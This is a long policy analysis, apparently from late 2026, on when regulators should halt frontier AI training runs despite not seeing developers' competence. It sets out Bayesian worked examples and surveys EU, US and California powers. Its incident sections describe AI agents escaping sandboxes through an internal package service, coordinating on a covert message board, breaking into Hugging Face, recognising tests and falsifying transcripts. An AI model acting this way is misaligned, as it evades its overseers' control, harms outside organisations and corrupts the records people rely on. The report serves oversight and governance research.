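# When a regulator should halt a frontier AI training run if it cannot see how competent the developer is

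## The decision and what the regulator cannot see

A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time, or trains such a model further. Only a few companies attempt these runs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the harm that governments fear from these models can happen during a run, so a regulator may have to decide when to stop one partway through.

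Whether a regulator should halt a training run depends heavily on who is doing the training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, the regulator has to judge the developer as well as the model. It knows less about the developer than the developer does, and halting the run would also cut off much of the evidence that could have improved its judgement.

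### The phases of a run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes how developers build a model in phases. They first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Developers then refine the base model in post-training, for example with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software and deploy it to their own staff or to customers.

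During a run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. A checkpoint lets staff test a partly trained model or resume an interrupted run. It is also a natural point for a regulator to decide whether the run should continue. In this report, a *stage* is the part of a run between two points at which a regulator can allow or stop what follows. A stage might be all of pre-training, or a few weeks of RL.

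Pre-training is the easiest phase to watch from outside because it is often the most computationally intensive, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that lawmakers relied on it because a regulator can track the scarce chips and energy that a large run consumes and use them to predict roughly how capable the model will be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But capability gains now come increasingly from post-training, and a regulator that watches only pre-training misses a growing share of them, so "training run" here also covers reinforcement learning. Even a precise measure of the computing used in a run does not show how skilled the people in charge of it are.

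### Harm before release

A model can do damage before customers can use it, because developers use their newest models internally first. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that such models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, and that insiders may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of the next model or copy the weights out of the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers cannot see enough to measure or govern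 these risks, and calls for specific disclosures.

Internal use can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model.

In 2026, several AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools with little supervision, reached systems they had no permission to touch while being tested. The best known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI attributed the intrusion in July to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed over 141,000 evaluation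 runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini had got into three companies in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

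Nearly all of these cases come from tests of hacking ability, so they show that harm before release is possible but give little idea of how often ordinary training would cause it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations to release the model GPT-6 Astra, treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk of internal development as well as of release.

### Ending, pausing, slowing and withholding

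Public discussion runs together several ways of intervening, and they differ in what they stop.

A *halt* ends the run. Whatever the later stages would have produced, and whatever they would have revealed, is lost.

A *pause* stops the run temporarily while evidence can still come in, and the run may resume. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 closely fit this definition. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned RL run. During the longer hold, staff did smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

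Slowing keeps every stage but spreads the stages out or starts them later. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). "Delays", the word in the title of the Axios report *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), is more accurate here than "paused", because nobody can yet have seen how the developer handles a run that has not begun. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development as a whole and favours slowing it.

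Finally, a developer can withhold a model's release without interrupting training. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within the user's permission. The company still hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A regulator that could only block release would have protected the public from that model as a product, but left the risks of training and internal use unchanged.

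The companies made all of these decisions themselves. Some are also building formal decision points into their runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safety review the company now requires before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to outside users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The model for this documentation is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) made the case for using them in frontier AI, with deployment as its main example and only a passing mention of the start of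 a training run. Two years later, OpenAI's proposal applies the idea during the run, which is when a regulator with a power to halt would have to act.

### Hidden ability and hidden care

The regulator faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal depends on the work of an agent who knows more about that work and wants a different result from it.

Suppose a homeowner needs a new roof. Each roofer has a fair idea of whether he is good, but the homeowner does not. If she offers everyone a price that suits an average roofer, she will tend to attract the bad ones, while the best go elsewhere. This problem is called *adverse selection*, and it comes from a hidden characteristic. Even a good roofer may skip the waterproof layer under the tiles, because it takes a day to install and nobody will ever look there. Trouble that comes from a hidden action like this is called *moral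 hazard*. If the roof leaks in its first winter, the homeowner cannot tell whether she hired a bad roofer, a good one who cut a corner, or a good one who did everything right but met a freak storm.

A regulator watching a training run cannot easily tell a developer's *competence* from its *effort*. Competence is the developer's lasting capacity to train and contain a model safely. Effort is the care it takes in a given stage, which uses resources. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring of models adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, and concedes that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Someone who knew only that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face could not have said whether the company lacked the skill to contain them or had the skill but put too little effort into using it. It is also possible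 that containing such agents is harder than anyone in the industry had understood, a fact about the technology that would apply to every developer.

Even a developer's good conduct can be hard to confirm. The commentator at techtrenches.dev, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its six-week delay took place, since no outsider saw the original start date and none will see the actual one. He still believes that the company moved something, because it disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

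A regulator in this position can still learn from what it does see, and Bayesian updating is the standard account of how. The regulator starts with a probability for each possibility, works out how likely a new observation would be under each one, and shifts weight towards the possibilities that make the observation more likely. Suppose that 100 roofers in a town each lay one roof, and that 50 of them are good. In the first winter, 5 of the good roofers' roofs leak and 20 of the bad ones' do. A homeowner who hired one of the roofers at random starts with a 50% chance of having a good one. If the roof leaks, the roofer is one of 25, of whom 5 are good, so the chance falls to 20%. If it stays dry, the roofer is one of the other 75, of whom 45 are good, so the chance rises to 60%. A dry roof changes the estimate less than a leak does because most roofs stay dry whether the roofer is good or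 bad.

No published model appears to combine a developer's privately known ability, its hidden effort and a regulator's decision to halt a training run. Research on experimentation covers when to give up on a project of uncertain worth. Studies of reputation cover people who know that others are judging their ability from results, and studies of regulatory approval cover a regulator who must rule on a product while its maker controls the tests. Most recent economic papers on AI concern what developers privately learn about the technology, and those results do not automatically apply to what developers know about their own competence. The analysis below therefore draws on several literatures, which is itself a source of doubt.

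### A run in two stages

An invented example illustrates the trade-offs. A training run has two stages, each worth +2 to society if the developer is competent and −3 if it is not. These values include expected harm. During each stage, an *incident* may occur, which is a visible but contained safety failure that the regulator can use as evidence about the developer's competence.

| Developer | Worth of a stage to society | Chance of an incident in a stage |
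|---|---|---|
| Competent, takes care | +2 | 0.10 |
| Competent, takes no care | +2 | 0.25 |
| Incompetent | −3 | 0.40 |

The developer gains 10 from permission for the second stage and loses 1 by taking care. These figures are on the developer's own scale and do not count towards society's total. For simplicity, care affects only the chance of an incident. The regulator cannot see whether the developer took care, but what it can infer from an incident depends on this. An incident is four times as likely from an incompetent developer as from a competent and careful one, but only 1.6 times as likely as from a competent developer who took no care. If the regulator suspects that competent developers are not taking care, an incident is therefore much weaker evidence of incompetence.

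The developer's *reputation*, p, is the regulator's current probability that the developer is competent. The expected worth of a stage is then 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, which is zero at p = 0.6. At a reputation of 0.7 the stage is worth +0.5, and at 0.5 it is worth −0.5. So a regulator that expects to learn nothing from the stage should allow it only if p is at least 0.6. If the stage would teach the regulator something useful for its next decision, the calculation changes. The threshold depends only on the two payoffs. If an incompetent developer's stage were worth −18 instead of −3, the threshold would be 0.9. People who disagree about halting a real run may therefore agree about the developer's reputation but disagree about how bad a stage run by an incompetent developer would be.

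At any threshold short of certainty, the regulator will make two kinds of mistakes. It can halt a competent developer, which forgoes a gain of 2 for each stage lost, or allow an incompetent one to continue, which causes a loss of 3 per stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early risk useless or harmful interventions and those who wait for proof leave society exposed. That dilemma concerns a technology's effects rather than a particular developer's competence, but it involves the same trade-off between mistaken intervention and unprevented harm.

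Letting an incompetent developer continue is an easier error to notice than halting a competent one. An incompetent developer that the regulator lets through both stages has a 64% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.6 × 0.6, if the stages are independent), and people can then ask who gave permission. Some competent developers will have incidents too, and letting them continue will look like a mistake even though it was not. Halting a competent developer produces no event that would reveal the error. The developer can protest, but an incompetent one would make the same protest, and the stages that might have told them apart never take place.

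## Who can stop a run, and on what evidence

A regulator can make these mistakes only if the law lets it stop a run. As of early December 2026, no statute in force in the European Union or the United States appears to give an official an express power to stop a frontier training run partway through. Existing powers mostly concern release and disclosure. Two bills in the US House of Representatives and a set of recommendations in California would go further, though one of the bills would probably not apply to training.

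### Powers in force

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. Under Article 91 it can ask a developer for documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model and request technical access, including to the source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised serious concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores these requests up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

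A company can only withdraw or recall a model that it has already put on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes earlier research, testing and development from the Act. According to recital 97 in the Act's preamble, the duties also do not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, the Commission's powers largely do not cover a model that is still in training or that only the developer's staff use. The opposing argument is that, under the Act, developers of the most capable models are expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission could therefore know about a large run while it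 is under way, but Article 93 gives it no obvious way to order a stop.

American states have so far concentrated on making developers report. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers (California Governor's Office, 2026). Developers have 15 days to file most incident reports, according to CalMatters. Since a stage of reinforcement learning may last only a few weeks, the state could learn of an incident after the next stage has begun. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has a related law, SB 315. California cannot currently order an immediate shutdown of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The accord that AI companies signed at the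 White House in 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot force a shutdown either.

### The federal restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The US government has intervened over frontier models without a law written for the purpose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports a statement by two congressmen that the Department of Commerce used export controls in 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, calls the measure a temporary block on the models' public release. Both accounts rely on Ted Lieu, one of the congressmen, who cited the case while arguing for new powers.

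This intervention limited who could use the models but left Anthropic free to go on training them or their successors. The department acted because of the models' capabilities, which are little evidence of how well Anthropic had contained them. A more careful company with equally capable models would have given the department the same reason to act. The case therefore shows that the government was willing to improvise when it feared a model, but not that it could judge a developer partway through a run.

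### Two bills in Congress

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to replace such improvisation with a standing power. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". This could be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident could also be covered if a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, conceals a capability from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, even if it causes no damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Officials would have no direct access to the developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the company would carry out the order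 itself. Officials could then check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

Despite its name, the bill would probably not stop a training run. It applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, but a new model in training has no customers or revenue. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

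The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, including training, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill covers a company once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it has released nothing. To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and in which the model helps someone with a weapon, commits certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

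The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. These orders would pause a run rather than halt it, although repeated renewals could prolong the pause, and a company with tens of thousands of idle chips might abandon the run anyway. The Kill Switch bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), so that the run could be resumed. The same records would help investigators work out what had gone wrong.

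Neither bill had become law by 26 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Kill Switch bill was still in committee, although Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. In November she published a new outline that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but no bill text had followed. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of "superintelligence", however competent the developer.

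### California's proposed shutdown order

The most detailed plan for an emergency stop is California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom released in mid-November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. To trigger a stop, an AI system must pose an imminent danger that its developer "cannot or will not" contain (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the system, according to UA.News.

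The words "cannot or will not" correspond closely to competence and effort, and the state could act without working out which the developer lacked. But it could act only after a grave danger had arisen and the developer had failed to deal with it, when the regulator would no longer need to infer much from the developer's reputation.

An order would take effect at once, before any court had reviewed it. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, which may be the state's best chance to learn why the developer failed. It would also identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

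Whether the order would cover training depends on how legislators write the law. Companies would have to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers. These include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report. A company would therefore have a tested way to stop a run, which the state could presumably order it to use. Al Bayan also reports that the plan treats full shutdown as a last resort and notes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. That difficulty is a practical reason to want the power to stop training, when the developer still controls the only copies.

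Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They can introduce new bills from 7 December. CalMatters reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Timing could be a problem, because an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, as Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which supports the plan. An urgency measure would apply immediately but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ends.

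### Stopping a run without an emergency

California's recommendations also include slower ways to restrain training, and these have more to do with the developer's competence. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent verifiers would check companies against them "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the governor's announcement, published by Random Lengths News. The state would license the verifiers and receive their findings unredacted. Companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, Wiblin reports, a court could require that proof before allowing any further model development.

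The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the regulator in the invented example thinks a developer's reputation is between 0.5 and 0.7 but cannot tell whether it is above the break-even point of 0.6. The run continues if the regulator has to prove that the developer falls short, but stops if the developer has to prove that it does not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing. California would put the burden on companies for ordinary compliance. A company that cannot yet demonstrate its competence would therefore fare very differently under the two rules.

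California's plan would also let the state limit the use of AI to develop AI. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. A cap would constrain training without ending a particular run. Wiblin notes that it would work only if companies could not evade the law's definition of AI research by relabelling their projects. Becerra did not mention the cap when he listed the parts of the plan he welcomed.

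### What an official would know

Most of these proposals would give regulators more evidence than they have now. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and an auditor would check each year whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. This audit mainly tests effort, since a developer can faithfully follow a weak framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, which comes closer to testing competence.

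The verifier could see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems. It would have to report at least every six months, so some runs would start and finish between two reports. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. California would cut the deadline for most incident reports to 48 hours. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The plan's remedies include revoking the licences of verifiers that lose their independence, and perhaps having the state assign verifiers to companies.

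Even with better evidence, an official would still need grounds to stop a run. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the break-even calculation in the example. A developer could fail that assessment without meeting the separate test for an emergency order.

In the example, suppose a developer begins with a reputation of 0.7, the regulator assumes that competent developers take care, and an incident occurs in the first stage. The reputation falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or about 0.37, and the expected value of the second stage becomes about −1.2. On these numbers, the regulator should stop the run. But because the incident was contained, it does not necessarily show that a catastrophe is imminent, or that the developer cannot or will not contain its model. An official with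 only an emergency power might therefore have to let the second stage go ahead.

### For and against standing emergency powers

Supporters argue that officials should know what authority they have before an emergency begins. Lieu wants the federal government to have a "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, and the restrictions on Mythos and Fable support his point because the department had to rely on an export law. A standing power also gives companies a reason to prepare, and an order to stop is of little use if the developer has never checked that it can comply. Under California's plan, independent evaluators would check each company's shutdown procedure, and the company would have to test how the procedure might fail, for example if the model resisted or copied its weights elsewhere.

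The main objection is that the triggers are vague enough to abuse. The Kill Switch bill's definition of loss of control includes a system pursuing an unintended goal outside testing, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, this could cover trivial misbehaviour that developers see often. The FRONTIER Act's trigger sounds stricter, but Trahan's summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This could mean that the catastrophe must be close, or only that the risk exists today, which could be true of any sufficiently capable model. A Secretary who preferred the second reading could stop a developer merely for having a poor reputation or being out of political favour.

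The two bills differ considerably in the procedures that could limit the damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, orders expire and go to Congress, a federal court can review them, and the Secretary has to defend them. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would first appeal to the same Secretary who issued the order, and the appeal would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force meanwhile, although the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Wiblin expects companies to challenge a Californian law on grounds of free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders and, for the shutdown power in particular, due process. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could interrupt work at businesses that rely on a model. That objection is much weaker for a model still in training,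 because no customer depends on it yet.

More precise triggers would reduce the scope for abuse, but officials would have to wait longer to act. A trigger such as ten deaths is easy to verify, but an order issued then comes too late to save those people. To act earlier, officials have to judge what the model and its developer are likely to do next. Courts will find that judgement harder to check, particularly since no later event would show that a halt was a mistake. The objection about abuse is therefore strongest against early orders, which would be the most useful during training. It is a better argument for time limits, written reasons and a duty to investigate afterwards than for withholding the power altogether.

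| Authority and status | Trigger | Evidence available | Does an order reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act (in force) | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | Documents, model evaluations, technical access | Largely not before a model reaches the market |
| US Department of Commerce, export controls (used in 2026) | Hacking abilities of Mythos and Fable | Not specified in the public accounts | No; the restrictions concerned access and release |
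| California, SB 53 (in force) | No shutdown power | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | No |
| US Department of Homeland Security, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident outside structured testing | Incident reports, subpoenas; inspections after an order | Probably not |
| US Department of Commerce, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Incident reports, audits, verifiers' assessments and referrals | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time |
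| California, emergency order (recommendation) | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Verifiers' unredacted findings, reports within 48 hours | Probably, depending on the bill |
| California, court order (recommendation) | Developer cannot prove that it meets state standards | Verifiers' unredacted findings | Yes, as a condition of further development |

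## What a run reveals about competence

In the example, one incident lowered a developer's reputation from 0.7 to about 0.37, which was enough to justify stopping the run. How much a real incident should lower a developer's reputation depends on how much more often incompetent developers have incidents than competent ones do. Regulators saw many incidents in 2026 but learned little about how those rates compare.

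### How a stage changes the odds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A reputation of 0.6 means the odds of competence are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. After each stage, the regulator multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what it observed if the developer is competent, divided by the probability of the same observation if the developer is not.

We assume for now that competent developers take care. A competent developer completes a stage without an incident 90% of the time and an incompetent one 60% of the time, so a clean stage multiplies the odds that the developer is competent by 1.5. An incident has a 10% chance if the developer is competent and a 40% chance if it is not, so it multiplies those odds by 0.25. If the regulator initially puts the probability of competence at 0.6, it would rise to 0.69 after one clean stage or fall to 0.27 after one incident.

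It takes four clean stages to outweigh an incident. An incident divides the odds that the developer is competent by four, while three clean stages multiply them by about 3.4 and four multiply them by about 5.1. If the probability that a developer is competent starts at 0.6, it ends at about 0.65 after an incident and four clean stages.

At a reputation of 0.6, the regulator expects an incident in only 22% of stages. The frequent small rises in reputation and the occasional large falls cancel out on average, so this asymmetry does not bias the regulator against developers. If competent developers take no care, a clean stage raises the reputation only from 0.6 to 0.65, and an incident lowers it only to 0.48.

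### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

Developers can point out that none of their training runs has caused a catastrophe. If each run independently has an unknown chance q of causing one, the probability of completing n runs without a catastrophe is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For n of about 20 or more, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

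Twenty runs without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance of catastrophe of up to about 15% per run. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. This assumes that every run carries the same risk, but each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last, so a good record with weaker models may not carry over.

A run without a catastrophe also reveals little about whether the developer is competent. Suppose that a catastrophe happens in 1 in 1,000 runs by competent developers and in 1 in 100 runs by incompetent ones. Incompetent developers are then ten times as dangerous, but a run without a catastrophe multiplies the odds of competence by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A developer's reputation, meaning the probability that it is competent, would rise from 0.6 to 0.602. To learn about competence from a few runs,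 a regulator has to look at smaller failures, which are common enough to reveal differences between developers.

### What makes incidents hard to interpret

Harder tasks cause more incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some were impossible because the vulnerability could not be exploited. A developer equally skilled at containment but running easier tests might have had no incident.

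The regulator should therefore ask how often a competent developer would have had an incident on the same tasks. If hard tests raised the chance of an incident to 30% for competent developers and 60% for incompetent ones, an incident would halve the odds that the developer is competent instead of cutting them to a quarter.

Incidents also depend on luck. Over two stages, 19% of competent and careful developers have at least one incident, while 36% of incompetent ones have none. If the regulator gives every developer a starting reputation of 0.6, about 23% of those with two clean stages will be incompetent.

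A regulator can also go wrong by counting the same failure many times. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents shared discoveries and persuaded each other to take part, so it is more sensible to count one large failure of containment, or a few connected ones, than 700 independent pieces of evidence about OpenAI.

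Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. After the break-in, OpenAI built a trap from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, went for the decoy targets in 56% of trials, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But in Astra's system card, which describes its tests, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the alignment results show. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two tests measure different things, but the second suggests a much smaller improvement.

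When models recognise tests, this mainly weakens good results as evidence of competence. In the example, suppose that models recognise half of the situations in which they would otherwise have caused an incident, and behave well in those. The chance of an incident falls to 5% for competent developers and 20% for incompetent ones. An incident still cuts the odds that the developer is competent to a quarter of their previous value, but a clean stage now multiplies those odds by only 1.19.

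Differences in detection can mislead a regulator more, because competent developers probably notice a larger share of their incidents. Suppose a competent developer has incidents in 10% of stages and notices all of them, while an incompetent one has incidents in 40% and notices a quarter. Both then record incidents in 10% of stages, and the regulator can't tell them apart. If the incompetent developer noticed even fewer, a clean record would be evidence of incompetence. A regulator therefore has to know how hard a developer looked for incidents before it can learn anything from the number reported. This problem arises even when everyone is honest, and deliberate concealment would make it worse.

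### The Hugging Face break-in

The first signs appeared two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to reach. It tried to break out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplies agents with software packages, and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the service to get online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

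On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders found that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and closed the security holes they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

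Agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July, linked the alert to the break-in the next day, and told the public on 21 July. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

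A regulator deciding on 1 July whether to allow another stage would have seen no public sign of trouble, although agents had held administrator access to an internal system for five days. OpenAI's leaders might not have been much better informed. The team that had noticed the message board in May did not convey its significance to the people who led the response in July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

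These missed signs are better evidence about OpenAI's competence than the break-in is. The attack depended partly on previously unknown vulnerabilities, and on a test that deliberately removed safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. That combination could have caught out a competent developer. Letting the run continue on 27 June is harder to excuse, because staff already knew that the agents were using Artifactory to get into the network. It is also worrying that OpenAI repaired specific holes and resumed testing within two days, only for the agents to escape again a day later.

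Some of the failure looks more like a lack of effort. In many of its training runs, OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), but it did not use them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests OpenAI could have contained the agents if it had put more effort into monitoring. But the company had improved its monitors by studying this incident, so the July versions might not have worked.

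The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report says the company learned from its internal alert of 19 July. Even on OpenAI's account, that alert was triggered by an attack on its own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to notice.

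Outside investigators could resolve only some of this. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. A developer's records of its models may therefore be unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. These would probably have revealed more about the company's competence than the agents' behaviour did.

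### Anthropic's evaluations and California's lawsuit

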